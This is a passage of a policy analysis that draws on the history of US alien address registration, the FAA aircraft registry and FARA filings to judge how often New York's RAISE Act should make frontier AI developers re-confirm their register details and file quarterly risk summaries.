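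The INS also occasionally used missed reports in deportation cases. In *Bufalino v. Holland* (1960), its charges against Russell Bufalino, an organised-crime figure, included failing to report in January 1956 and 1957 and re-entering the country without inspection. GAO found just a few such cases, and this one suggests that the address rule served partly as an extra charge against people the government wanted to remove for other reasons.

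### Why Congress ended the annual and quarterly reports

Congress repealed both duties on 29 December 1981, in section 11 of the *Immigration and Nationality Act Amendments of 1981*. GAO, drawing on congressional and INS documents, gives three reasons: ending the programme would save between $542,000 and $800,000, the address information was used mainly for statistics, and the Office of Management and Budget wanted to spare the public about 470,000 hours of form-filling a year. A floor statement on an earlier version of the bill, reproduced in *Session #96 · 1979–81*, attributes the $800,000 estimate to the Congressional Budget Office and calls it an annual saving.

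These sums are small for a register of this size. For the 5.4 million reports of 1980, the saving was between 10 and 15 cents a report, and the time was about five minutes a report. The claim about statistical use is also only partly right, because GAO lists the FBI, the Secret Service and the Drug Enforcement Administration among the agencies that used the reports to locate people.

The better explanation is that the INS had more urgent work. The *1981 Annual Report of the Immigration and Naturalization Service* describes a year dominated by the aftermath of the Mariel boatlift, which had brought 125,000 Cubans, and by the arrival of thousands of Haitians. It calls the 1981 law "INS efficiency legislation" and does not discuss the loss of the address reports. The INS collected a final round of reports from millions of people for January 1981 but never processed them.

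Congress still saw a use for regular confirmation when it had a specific reason to watch a small group. The same law required foreign doctors training in the United States to send the Attorney General a yearly affidavit that they were in good standing and would go home afterwards. It also required an annual report to Congress with each doctor's name and address. For vocational students, the law created a visa on condition that their schools reported anyone who stopped attending. A school that failed to report promptly would lose its approval, which gave it a reason to comply.

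Everyone else had to report a change of address within ten days of moving. The Attorney General could also order people from chosen countries to report their current addresses on ten days' notice, and the U.S. Code's *Notices of change of address* still contains both provisions. Apart from such orders, officials could no longer infer anything when a visitor or resident sent no notice.

### A simple model of stale entries

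Nobody measured how quickly the addresses went out of date after 1981, but a simple model illustrates the process. Suppose each registrant makes unreported moves at an average rate of L a year. The chance that an entry is still correct after t years is e^(−Lt), so the share of out-of-date entries is 1 − e^(−Lt). If L is 0.1, about 10 per cent of entries are out of date after one year, 39 per cent after five and 63 per cent after ten. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe the actual register.

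That rate is within the range the 1944 survey implies. L would be about 0.015 if 5 per cent of entries had gone stale in the roughly three and a half years since registration, and about 0.15 if 40 per cent had.

If everyone also re-confirms their address once a year, the share of out-of-date addresses drops to zero at each confirmation, climbs to about 9.5 per cent over the next twelve months, and averages just under 5 per cent. If a fifth of registrants never respond, their entries go unconfirmed for the full ten years and account for most of the errors.

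| Duty, with L = 0.1 | Average share stale after ten years |
|---|---|
| Change notices only | 63% |
| Yearly confirmation, everyone answers | 5% |
| Yearly confirmation, a fifth never answer | 16.5% |
| Quarterly confirmation, a fifth never answer | 13.6% |
| Yearly confirmation, a tenth never answer | 10.7% |

Asking people to confirm their addresses four times as often cuts the share of out-of-date records by about three percentage points, while halving the number of people who never answer cuts it by almost six. For a register of this kind, following up with people who don't reply would help more than asking everyone more often.

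Confirmation also lets officials identify entries they should distrust. If a fifth of people never answer, officials can set those entries aside, and on average only about 5 per cent of the rest will be out of date. With change notices alone, 63 per cent of entries are wrong, and officials cannot tell from the file which ones.

The model overstates the share of stale records under change notices because it ignores later reported moves, which correct entries left wrong by unreported ones. It also assumes that people who never answer move as often as everyone else. If they moved three times as often, the stale share with yearly confirmation would be about 23 per cent instead of 16.5.

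### The searches of 2001 and 2002

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, two members of Congress asked GAO why the INS could not reliably locate non-citizens. From October 2001 to September 2002, GAO's staff reviewed the law and INS reports going back to 1941, watched clerks handle change notices at headquarters, and interviewed officials at the INS, the FBI, the Secret Service and the task force that tracked foreign terrorists. Their evidence about accuracy comes from three searches by other officials. GAO did not independently verify the figures from those searches or check a sample of addresses itself.

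The largest search for people to interview began on 9 November 2001, when the Attorney General told federal prosecutors to find 4,793 temporary visitors who might know something about terrorists. Prosecutors established that 681 were no longer in the country, which left 4,112 to find. By 26 February 2002 they had located and interviewed 2,261, and the other two searches were less successful.

| Whom officials sought | Number sought | Result |
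|---|---|---|
| Visitors who might know of terrorists | 4,112 | 1,851 not located and interviewed (45%) |
| Students in the San Diego area who might have known the hijackers | 45 | None at the INS address; 35 still missing after schools supplied addresses (78%) |
| People from selected countries who had ignored removal orders | 5,046 | 4,334 not arrested by 24 June 2002 (86%) |

The 45 per cent figure is not the register's error rate. Some of the missing visitors may have left the country without a record, because the INS lacked many departure forms, and a few of those located had declined an interview. But the task force had already supplemented the INS addresses with public databases, so the INS's own information was probably worse than the figure suggests. The people under removal orders had reason to hide, and no self-reported address would have led officials to many of them.

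The interview search could not measure compliance with the duty to report a move, either. It used a database of the addresses visitors gave on arrival. The INS did not enter change-of-address notices in that database, so a visitor's listed address would have been the same whether or not they had reported moving.

### Why the notices did not keep the records current

Besides non-compliance by registrants, GAO found that the INS did not publicise the duty to report address changes, enforce it or process the notices properly.

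The INS no longer told people when they arrived that they had to report changes of address. Its own regulations required it to stock the form in post offices, but it had made no arrangement with the Postal Service to do so. It was receiving an estimated 111,500 change notices a year, or about two for every hundred of the 5.4 million people who had reported in 1980, compared with roughly 17 per hundred in the early 1940s. The non-citizen population had grown a great deal since 1980, so the true rate was even lower.

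On 22 July 2002 the Attorney General announced a rule that restated the duty to report address changes, and the INS received about 700,000 notices within two months, more than it would normally have received in six years. Non-citizens also had new reasons to fear the penalty at the time, and some may have filed as a precaution without having moved, so the surge does not show that ignorance of the duty had been the main problem. Part of the increase lasted. By 2004 the government was processing about 550,000 forms a year from temporary visitors alone, according to GAO's *Alien Registration* (2005).

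GAO found no sign that the INS had used the removal penalty since the early 1970s. An internal instruction of March 1972 told staff that failing to report an address should not normally be the sole basis for prosecution or removal. Officials also said that the INS had to certify that it held no notice from a person before removing them, and that its files were too disordered for anyone to certify this honestly. People who knew the INS did not enforce the penalty had little reason to report their addresses.

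The processing failure was the most basic because it left records out of date even when people obeyed the law. Suppose a student moved from San Diego to Chicago and mailed the form within ten days. Clerks in Washington would look for her paper file so they could forward the form. The INS kept no such file for most temporary visitors, so the clerks would put the form in a box, which GAO's diagram of the process shows under a desk, until someone had time for more research. Nobody would enter the new address in any database, so an investigator looking for her the next year would go to San Diego.

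The INS handled cards for people with files little better. It kept names and addresses in at least sixteen databases, and no written procedure required staff to update them all. Its service centres updated only one database from the cards they received, and its district offices might update none.

The INS got much better addresses when people were waiting for something. In 1981 it issued almost two million registration cards, and the share returned because of an invalid address fell from about 5 per cent to 2. Those people wanted their cards and had given their addresses recently, so comparing their addresses with those in old files is not a fair test of the clerks' work. Two decades later, investigators likewise told GAO that people applying for an immigration benefit or a bank loan gave accurate addresses because they had an incentive to.

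### Repairing the register or abandoning it

In 2002 GAO recommended that the INS publicise the duty to report address changes, put forms in post offices, keep its databases consistent, and store notices well enough to certify that a person had not sent one. It also recommended that the agency drop the 1972 instruction, ask for Social Security numbers to tell apart people with the same name, and study other sources of addresses. GAO did not promise that these steps would locate everyone, since people in the country illegally would still have reason not to report.

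GAO closed five of its seven recommendations as not implemented. The immigration service did publicise the duty and put the form online, but it judged that stocking paper forms in post offices, at over $1 million, would cost too much. It declined to collect Social Security numbers because of the risk of identity theft. GAO was generous in counting the study of other address sources as done, because the agency had mostly studied the cost of the post-office displays. GAO had suggested matching the records with those of other agencies, buying commercial data or bringing back the annual report.

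The certificates failed because the government split the INS in 2003, leaving one agency to receive the notices and another to enforce the law. The receiving agency could not vouch that its data were completely reliable, and said that certifying a missing notice was the enforcement agency's job. New York has divided the work in the same way, between DIGIT and the attorney general. The two offices can easily share a file, but somebody has to make sure that they do.

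In 2005, GAO examined whether to revive annual reports for temporary visitors only. Officials estimated that processing costs would rise from $1.6 million a year to at least $4.6 million, excluding enforcement. Sixteen of the 17 immigration agents GAO interviewed expected the reports to be of limited use in locating people. Agents in four cities did not use the existing change-of-address notices in their investigations, preferring driving licence, credit and court records. GAO concluded that the benefit might not justify the cost.

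That conclusion is sound for the people the agents usually looked for, who were avoiding the government. The 17 interviews are weaker evidence about everyone else. An official of the terrorist-tracking task force saw some value in a yearly list of visitors known to be in the country on a given date. The 2001 interview search was partly for potential witnesses, some of whom might have answered an annual letter.

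Morawetz and Fernández-Silber review the same history and draw a more radical conclusion. They argue that each of the country's successive registration efforts fell apart, and they call on the government to suspend enforcement of the remaining laws and abandon registration, citing contemporary values and limited resources. Their main concern is harm to individuals. They argue that the Border Patrol uses the idea of a comprehensive register to justify arrests, and that people face detention merely for not carrying proof of their status.

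GAO disagrees with Morawetz and Fernández-Silber less about the facts than about whether the register can be repaired at an acceptable cost. The five unimplemented recommendations and GAO's own doubt about annual reports support abandoning it. The January programme counts against abandoning it, because it ran for thirty years at modest cost and Congress ended it to save money and paperwork, not because people had stopped replying. But a cheap and accurate register could make wrongful arrests easier, so better administration would not answer the objection about harm.

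The objection that registrants could be arrested for not carrying their papers has little force against New York's register, because its registrants are AI companies. The objection about resources is also weaker, since a clerk could telephone every registrant in a day.

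## How often AI developers would need to re-confirm, and what

How often an AI developer should have to re-confirm a detail depends on how quickly that detail changes, and its details change at very different speeds. New York's office would learn little by telephoning a developer every week to ask for its head-office address, or every two years to ask which models it was training.

### Renewals, change notices and periodic reports

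Besides change notices, registers have two ways to keep their information current. With renewal, registrants must re-confirm their details by a set date or their entry lapses. With periodic reports, they provide new information each time, usually about what they have done or found since the last report.

Suppose a developer moves its head office in March and forgets to send a change notice, which would have put the new address on file within days. In May it starts a three-month training run for a model that only its own staff will use. The next renewal will correct the address, perhaps almost two years late, but will probably omit the run, which will have finished long before. A quarterly training report would cover the run by the autumn but might never include the new address.

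A renewal or a periodic report also has a due date, so a clerk can see when one is missing. The INS could not tell when a settled resident had failed to send a change notice.

New York combines all three devices by requiring developers to renew the disclosure statement every two years, renew it early after a material change, and submit quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* lists both the filing and the summaries among the duties that begin on 1 January 2027. But the Act sets no calendar dates for the summaries, and a developer can propose its own schedule. Until the office sets dates, it will have trouble establishing that a summary is late.

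The Act handles safety frameworks less well. The New York State Senate required each large developer to review its framework at least once a year, and to publish any material modification, with a justification, within thirty days. A company that reviews its framework without changing it need not tell anyone, so an unchanged web page could mean that staff checked the framework last month or that they have ignored it for three years. A dated line confirming each review would show which is true.

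### How fast the particulars of a developer change

Ownership of the leading developers has changed often, and sometimes drastically. xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, leaving its non-profit foundation with about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft with about 27 per cent. Nvidia took a stake in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026. Nobody needs a register to notice deals of this size, but funding rounds are easier to miss. Anthropic, then privately held, raised money in March and again in September 2025, and a round like that can move an investor across New York's 5 per cent ownership threshold without any announcement.

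**Contacts.** New York asks for three contacts, presumably because people leave. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI was advertising for a new head of preparedness, the person responsible for planning against severe risks from its models. If, for illustration, contacts stay in post for three years on average and leave independently of one another, the chance that all three have gone is about 2 per cent after one year and 11 per cent after two. With ten companies on the register and a two-year cycle, about one company would have nobody left at the listed numbers by the end of the cycle. The real chances are probably higher, because colleagues often leave together.

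OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five new American data-centre sites on a single day in September 2025. Two months later Anthropic announced data centres in Texas and New York. These buildings take many months to finish, so asking for their locations once a year would be enough. But the site running a particular job can change in a week, so a yearly answer about that could soon be out of date.

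**Model versions.** Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. A list of models filed once every two years would be out of date within months. The Act already requires a public transparency report whenever a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so the register only needs to link to those reports, though these don't cover models that stay inside the company.

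If developers renewed their registration every two years, a three-month training run starting at a random time would have a one in eight chance of being under way on a renewal date. The other seven in eight would never be entered in the register, so the problem is missing entries rather than outdated ones.

**Internal use.** A manager can give an internal model new permissions in an afternoon, so no practical schedule would capture every change. A quarterly report can still describe what the company allowed during that period. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would have developers disclose this kind of use to the federal government. New York's quarterly summaries are the closest current equivalent, though they cover only risk assessments.

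These rates of change suggest the following schedule.

| Particular | Typical pace of change | Device that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name, business names, head office | Years | Two-year renewal, plus a change notice |
| Owners above the reporting line | Each merger or funding round | Change notice with a fixed deadline; renewal catches what it misses |
| Three contacts | A few years each | Yearly test message that each must answer |
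| Data-centre sites | Months | Yearly re-confirmation |
| Released models | Every few months | Public report at release, already compulsory |
| Training runs and unreleased models | Weeks to months | Quarterly report that includes plans |
| Internal use | Days | Quarterly report, plus incident reports |

New York's two-year cycle suits most of what its statement now contains, but two years would be too long an interval for training runs, unreleased models and internal use. If the office uses its rulemaking power to ask about these, it should add the questions to the quarterly filing and keep the two-year form short.

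### A register of training runs under the stale-entry model

The stale-entry model from the alien register gives a rough idea of how much the re-confirmation interval matters. New York has no register of training runs, but one could list each run's site, its planned size and the model it is meant to produce. If each entry had unreported changes at an average rate of L a year, and every developer re-confirmed fully and truthfully every T years, the average share of stale entries over a cycle would be 1 − (1 − e^(−LT))/(LT).

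With L at 0.4 and a two-year cycle, LT is 0.8 and an average of 31 per cent of entries are stale, rising to 55 per cent just before each renewal. With a quarterly cycle, LT is 0.1 and the average is about 5 per cent.

Both inputs are assumptions, since nobody has measured how often the details of a training run change without being reported. The rate would be 0.4 if developers revised each entry once a year on average and reported three out of five revisions. The true rate could easily be higher, because engineers adjust large runs as they go.

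| Unreported changes per entry a year (assumed) | Two-year cycle | Yearly cycle | Quarterly cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 18% | 5% |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 12% |
| 2 | 75% | 57% | 21% |

If a detail changes 0.1 times a year on average, which might be about right for head-office addresses, re-confirming it every two years works tolerably well, and quarterly filing would raise the share of current entries by only eight percentage points. If it changes once or twice a year, most entries in a register re-confirmed every two years would, on average, be out of date.

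The average depends only on the product of L and T, so halving the number of unreported changes lowers it as much as halving the interval. If developers reported four revisions in five instead of three, a two-year cycle would average 18 per cent, the same as a yearly cycle with three in five reported. A fixed deadline for change notices, which section 1428 lacks, might therefore help as much as an extra renewal. This equivalence holds only if everyone answers. That was never realistic with millions of non-citizens, but with a dozen or so companies the office can phone any that don't.

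### The quarterly reports proposed in 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) set out a schedule of this kind. The US Commerce Department proposed the rule in September 2024 under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. It covered any American company that was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. It also covered anyone acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would complete a 10^26 run in under twelve days, so the second trigger covered companies that could start such a run at short notice.

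Companies would have emailed the Bureau on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each notice would have covered plans for the next six months, so the April notice would have run to the middle of October and the July notice to the middle of January. A run planned for September would normally appear in both. This overlap adds a safeguard with little extra work, because a company that left a run out of one notice would have to leave it out of the next as well to keep it hidden.

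The notice was short. The Bureau would then send questions about training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and what its testers had found when they tried to make the model misbehave. Companies had thirty days to answer, fourteen to complete an answer the Bureau found incomplete, and seven to clarify an answer.

The proposal also let companies leave the register, which the RAISE Act does not. A company with nothing more to report had to say so for seven consecutive quarters, and could then stop filing. New York could adopt a similar requirement for its quarterly summaries, which a company that has made no assessment may not owe. If such a company had to send a one-line statement saying so, the state would know that any company it had not heard from had missed a filing. It would also have reason to call the companies that reported no assessment.

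The rule was motivated more by defence than by public safety. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information on whether American industry can supply the military. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), the government needed to know how many companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence products, and what hostile groups might do with them. The Bureau chose quarterly reports to get timely information on a schedule companies could plan around, and asked for comments on the frequency.

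The quarterly system never started. The Bureau ran one compulsory survey in January 2024, and the comment period on the proposal closed that October. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025 (according to a note in the U.S. Code), and the Bureau appears never to have issued a final rule. The proposal is therefore useful as a design but not as evidence of whether companies would have reported on time or truthfully.

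Federal policy has since focused on the release of models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models in the 30 days before deployment, under an order that disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". By October, Conner (2026) was asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models the administration's framework covered, since officials had not published it. Whatever its terms, a review before release does not give officials routine information about training runs in progress or models kept in-house, which were the main subject of the 2024 proposal.

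### Why the aircraft registry made registrations expire

Evidence on how renewal works in practice has to come from other registers. The best documented is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) register of American civil aircraft. Like the INS, the FAA had long relied on change notices. Owners had to report a sale, a death, a scrapped aircraft or a new address, and many did not. By 2010 about a third of the register's 357,000 records were wrong, according to the FAA's *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010).

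The FAA had already tried periodic re-confirmation without success. Owners had to file a report every year between 1970 and 1978, and from 1980 whenever three years had passed without other activity on the record. The FAA could revoke the registration of an owner who failed to reply, but many forms came back undeliverable and others were never returned. Revocation orders went to the same bad addresses. The new owner of a sold aircraft might still be flying it, so the FAA kept the aircraft on the list to avoid giving its number to another one. Officials had no good way to pursue the missing reports, and they eventually told owners not to bother replying if nothing had changed. Owners were then being asked only to report changes, so once again a missing reply did not show whether the record was still correct.

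Some owners and financiers urged the FAA in 2008 to keep the three-yearly report and enforce it with fines or cancellations. The FAA answered that it already had those powers, and chose instead to make every registration expire. Owners had to re-register during the three years from October 2010 and then renew every three years. Officials no longer had to prove that an owner had neglected a duty before acting, because a registration ended automatically unless the owner re-registered or renewed.

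The FAA compared several intervals before it decided.

| Scheme | Expected error rate | Records in error | Cost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing three-yearly report | 36.5% | 132,100 | $8.4 million |
| Re-registration, then renewal every 7 years | 21.7% | 68,900 | $7.5 million |
| Re-registration, then renewal every 5 years | 12.5% | 37,600 | $13.8 million |
| Re-registration, then renewal every 3 years | 5.7% | 18,800 | $29.9 million |

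Only the 36.5 per cent rate describes the register as it stood. The FAA forecast the other rates before the first registration had expired, so they can't prove that renewal worked. In the forecasts, the error rate is 3.8 times as high with a seven-year interval as with a three-year one, although the interval is only 2.3 times as long. The stale-entry model predicts an increase of slightly less than 2.3 times. One possible reason for the gap is that a reminder posted to a seven-year-old address is less likely to arrive.

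Most of the expected improvement came from deletion. The FAA expected at least 100,000 aircraft not to re-register, about three-quarters of the number with bad records. Deleting scrapped aircraft makes a register more accurate, but if an owner forgets to renew an aircraft that is still flying, deleting it replaces an outdated entry with a gap in coverage. Because of this risk, the FAA held cancelled registration numbers back for five years in case the aircraft turned up. New York's office could similarly mark a lapsed developer as "expired" on its public list instead of removing the name.

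If registrations expire, a clerical mistake can also cause one to lapse. Airlines and lenders worried that a missed form would ground an aircraft in commercial service. The FAA responded with two reminders, the first 180 days before expiry, and closed the filing window two months early to leave time for processing. A lapsed statement in New York would be at least as disruptive, because the Act bars a developer from operating its frontier models in the state without a current statement. The Act does not mention reminders, but the office should send them to all three contacts.

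Later changes favored owners' convenience over accuracy. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to lengthen the term for private aircraft to seven years, and since January 2023 every registration has lasted that long. If the 2010 forecast was right, the longer term means an error rate of more than one in five.

### Late statements from foreign agents

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign governments and other foreign principals to register with the Justice Department. They must then send a statement every six months on their activities and the money they handled. Like AI developers, the registrants are few and mostly professional, and there were 360 of them at the end of 2014.

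The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the National Security Division's Enforcement and Administration* (2016) checked 78 of these registrants, whom the auditors picked because they seemed more likely to have problems.

| Filing | Deadline | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| New registration | 10 days after the agreement | 8 of 13 late, by 7 to 343 days |
| New contract by an existing registrant | 10 days after the agreement | 49 of 86 late, by 57 days on average |
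| Six-monthly statement | Twice a year | 39 of 78 registrants late at least once |

Twelve of the 78 had stopped filing or were more than six months behind. Staff thought those who had stopped had probably finished their work and never said so. The INS came to hold addresses for people who had died or left the country because of similar failures to report, but here the missing statements had at least drawn attention to the filers.

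The figures for contracts and statements are similar, but the first counts filings and the second counts people. If each registrant still under contract owed four statements over the two years, between about a fifth and a half of all statements were late or missing. For new contracts, which work like a change notice, the share was 57 per cent. Registrants who had filed many times before were apparently better at meeting fixed dates than at remembering to report events, although the ten-day deadline for contracts must explain some of the difference.

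According to Salon (2016), the Justice Department replied that more than half of the late filings had arrived within 30 days of the deadline. That is a fair defence of a lobbying register, but if a report is due at the start of a three-month training run and arrives 30 days late, a third of the run has already passed.

The audit gives a rate for only one point in time, but the problem was evidently old. Congress's audit office had raised timeliness in reports going back to 1974. The unit that ran the register had about eight staff, sent reminders irregularly and had no power to fine anyone. It had asked for that power twice in the 1990s without success, and by 2016 its staff were reluctant to use fines at all, for fear of discouraging people from disclosing. Prosecutors had brought seven criminal cases in fifty years. New York starts with better tools, since DIGIT and the attorney general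 can both seek penalties. But the FARA record is a reason not to assume that a short register will stay up to date on its own. Despite periodic notices from the unit, twelve of 78 sampled registrants had stopped filing or fallen far behind.

### What frequent filing costs

Frequent filing would take developers little staff time. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its quarterly reporting rule would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year, and thought that at most fifteen companies were above its thresholds. If there were fifteen, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or a sixth of one employee's time, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford.

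The Bureau's estimate leaves out the officials who would have to read the answers. If New York had ten registrants and an analyst needed a week to read each quarterly summary, compare it with the last one and ask questions, the forty summaries would fill almost a whole working year. Renewals every two years would average five short forms a year. The developers pay the office's costs, so it can probably afford the analyst, but it has to hire one before it asks for the reports.

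Registrants notice when they have to file more than anyone will read. Under FARA, agents must file copies of the material they distribute within 48 hours. Of the 457 items whose timing the auditors could check, 61 per cent were late. The unit had not enforced the deadline, and its staff thought that doing so would take a disproportionate amount of time. They wanted agents to send everything in with their six-monthly statements instead. Collecting fees also took up a significant amount of staff time, and brought in $283,441 in 2014. New York could avoid that by billing each developer once a year.

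States could also share the work of reading these summaries. California asks large developers for similar summaries of internal-use risk, and the RAISE Act lets New York's office pass its summaries to other government bodies, exempt from public-records requests. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as the secure channel. A bill proposed in Congress in July would instead require the very largest developers to retain licensed independent organisations to assess their risk management continuously (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). These organisations would see much more than a summary, but they would depend on fees from the companies they assess, a familiar weakness of auditing.

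The last drawback is false assurance. A current entry proves only that somebody filed a form, but people tend to read it as proof that the contents are right. In 2010, the FAA let owners renew online if nothing had changed but required a paper form for a new address, which tempted owners who had moved to declare that nothing had changed. New York's portal should make correcting an entry as easy as confirming it, and should leave the contact fields blank each time instead of showing the old names above an "accept" button.

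The public list carries a similar risk. If it gives only the names of developers that have filed, a company that filed twenty-three months ago looks the same as one that filed yesterday, and either may look approved. The FAA's website shows when each certificate was issued and when it expires, and nothing in the Act stops New York from publishing the same dates. The quarterly summaries are confidential, but from January 2028 the office must produce a yearly report, which could state how many summaries arrived late.

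## What registrants expect the government to do with the register

Deadlines and reminders keep a register current only if registrants are willing to answer. Under the 1940 Act and the laws that followed it, their willingness depended partly on what they thought officials would do with their answers.

### Why past use might affect later compliance

People register when they expect less harm from registering than from the penalty for not registering, given how likely each is. Registering does no harm if the records stay locked away, but people can lose their homes if officials use the records to make arrests. People have little other evidence, so they judge how officials will use a register by how officials used earlier ones. If this is right, a government that uses one register against the people on it should expect fewer people to sign the next.

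Suppose a man who has overstayed his visa counts deportation as a loss of $200,000 and prosecution for not registering as a loss of $20,000. If he puts the chance of prosecution at 5 per cent, not registering costs him $1,000 on average. Registering is the worse choice if it raises his chance of deportation by more than half a percentage point. If it raises that chance by ten points, he expects to lose $20,000, as much as he would lose if prosecution were certain. A heavier penalty does little as long as he expects registering to lead to deportation.

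Registering adds almost no risk for someone with a valid visa whose address the government already holds, so a small penalty or benefit is enough to get her to register. Other people comply without weighing the risks, and some never hear of the requirement. The argument that fear of misuse deters registration therefore applies only to people who know they must register and have something to lose by doing so. If it is correct, misuse of a register should reduce registration much more in some groups than in others.

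### The 1940 promises and the wartime records

When Earl Harrison took charge of the 1940 registration, he ruled out a witch hunt. He also told JTA that registration carried no "stigma or implication of hostility" towards loyal non-citizens. Less than eighteen months later, the government was using the registration files to keep track of people it now called enemies.

On 14 January 1942, five weeks after the United States entered the war, President Roosevelt ordered German, Italian and Japanese nationals to register again. History.com's *FDR orders “alien enemies” to register* (2009) calls the order a follow-up to the 1940 Act. The Department of Justice's *Regulations Governing Certificates of Identification for Aliens of Enemy Nationalities* required those aged fourteen or over to go to a post office with three photographs and give a fingerprint. The clerk asked for the receipt card from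 1940 and checked its number against the one on the new application, which linked the two files.

The questions went further than those of 1940. Applicants had to list every home and employer since January 1941, every club they had belonged to in the past five years, and relatives at home and abroad, including any in a foreign army. They could also name people who would vouch for their loyalty, but had to swear they had not paid for the use of the names. People in the eight western states, from Washington to Arizona, had eight days in early February to apply.

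One copy of each application went to the Alien Registration Division and the other to the nearest FBI field office. The applicant received a certificate, which they had to carry at all times and show to any police officer. Congress had left that requirement out of the 1940 Act. Anyone who changed their name, home or job had to tell both the division and the FBI immediately. Temporary visitors still had to send their quarterly letters.

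The 1940 records protected some people. The regulations exempted Koreans and Austrians who had registered as such in 1940, unless they had since chosen to become Japanese or German subjects. Japan ruled Korea at the time and Germany had annexed Austria, so a refugee from Vienna who had told the clerk "Austrian" in 1940 could be exempt when another who had said "German" was not.

The government kept the letter of its promise. The 1940 Act had always allowed officials to share the records with other agencies, and the FBI had held the fingerprint cards from the beginning. The 1942 regulations again called the answers "secret and confidential" and let the Attorney General decide who could see them. Registrants who took "confidential" to mean that the police would not use their answers had misunderstood. The secrecy clause protected them from neighbours and employers, but in 1942 the danger came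 from the government.

By early 1942 the Justice Department had arrested 2,192 Japanese, 1,393 German and 264 Italian nationals, according to ILRC (2026), a comment to the government from the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, which opposes registration. These figures do not show how many of these 3,849 people officials found through the 1940 register. The comment also attributes the internment of more than 120,000 people of Japanese descent to the 1940 Act. That overstates the Act's role, because many of the internees were American citizens, whom the Act did not register, and the army removed people from the west coast on the basis of ancestry. The register may have made it easier to find the non-citizens among them.

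Any effect of this wartime use on later compliance is hard to find. In 1942 Harrison, by then Commissioner of Immigration and Naturalization, reported that 263,950 German nationals had received certificates, according to JTA's *Immigration Commissioner Pledges He Will Speed Naturalization of Aliens in U.S. Army*. Enemy nationals who disobeyed risked internment. In January 1951 about 2.4 million non-citizens reported their addresses under a new law, even though its main target was Communists. Most of those who reported had never been "enemy aliens", and many of those who had been must have naturalised or left by then. The wartime experience therefore did not ruin the general register, but these totals could easily hide a lasting reluctance among Japanese or German immigrants.

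### Special registration from 2002

The 1940 Act let officials write special registration rules for groups such as temporary visitors. In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the Attorney General used a similar power to create the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System, usually called special registration. Bruno (2004) describes its rules in *Immigration*, a report for Congress.

Under the border part of the programme, which began in September 2002, inspectors fingerprinted and photographed visitors from five countries and others they judged to be a higher risk. Visitors who stayed had to report to an immigration office between the thirtieth and fortieth day with proof of where they lived, worked or studied, and to re-register every year. They had ten days to report a new address, employer or school.

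The government also called in men who were already in the country. Between November 2002 and January 2003 it published notices covering male temporary visitors aged sixteen or over from twenty-five countries. Most of these countries, though not North Korea, had Muslim majorities. The men had to go to an immigration office in person to give fingerprints and answer questions, and then return every year.

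By 30 September 2003 the programme had registered 177,260 people, 93,741 of them at the border and 83,519 at immigration offices. The ILRC says that over its life the programme led to removal proceedings against more than 13,000 people and produced no convictions for terrorism. Those 13,000 would be about 7 per cent of all registrants, or about 16 per cent of the men who registered at offices if all of them had registered there. Both percentages are rough because the ILRC's count covers a longer period than Bruno's registration figures.

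The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which took over immigration from the INS in 2003, said that registration at the border had identified a number of terrorists and criminals. This is consistent with the lack of convictions, since an inspector can turn someone away without a trial. But it does not justify the call-in of residents, which the department did not credit with the same results.

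For a man whose visa had expired, obeying the notice was riskier in the short term than ignoring it, because he had to go to an immigration office and hand over the evidence that he had no right to stay. Anyone whose friend or cousin had registered and been ordered to appear before an immigration judge would have known this.

Annual re-registration would have tested whether such experiences kept people away. The first men who had registered at offices were due back from November 2003, but on 2 December the department suspended both the annual requirement and the thirty-day visit. It said that newer systems for tracking visitors and students could serve the same purpose, that the change would reduce the burden on registrants and officials, and that staff could concentrate on selected people, some of whom it might call in more than once a year. It did not cite poor turnout. Nobody seems to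 have counted how many men the notices covered, so the first round has no compliance rate either.

Some men missed their deadline because they did not know about it, so the government reopened registration for the first two groups for twelve days in early 2003. It called the extra time "an act of grace". Its notices probably added to the confusion. One issued on 16 December 2002 listed Armenia by mistake, and officials replaced it two days later.

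The address rules of the time gave people another reason not to report where they lived. In 2001 the Board of Immigration Appeals decided that a judge could not order someone's removal in their absence if they had not received the hearing notice and could not legally be treated as having received it. This made people harder to remove if the INS did not have their address. In July 2002 the INS proposed to warn applicants that it would send hearing notices to their last reported address and hold them responsible for any notice sent there. The proposal would have removed an advantage of not reporting an address, but it gave people no reason to trust the INS.

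### The general duty revived in 2025

For decades, many people who had crossed the border without inspection could not have registered even if they had wanted to. The regulations listed forms for visa holders, refugees and others who dealt with the immigration system. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that now runs registration, said in a statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service that those who had crossed without inspection had "no direct way to register".

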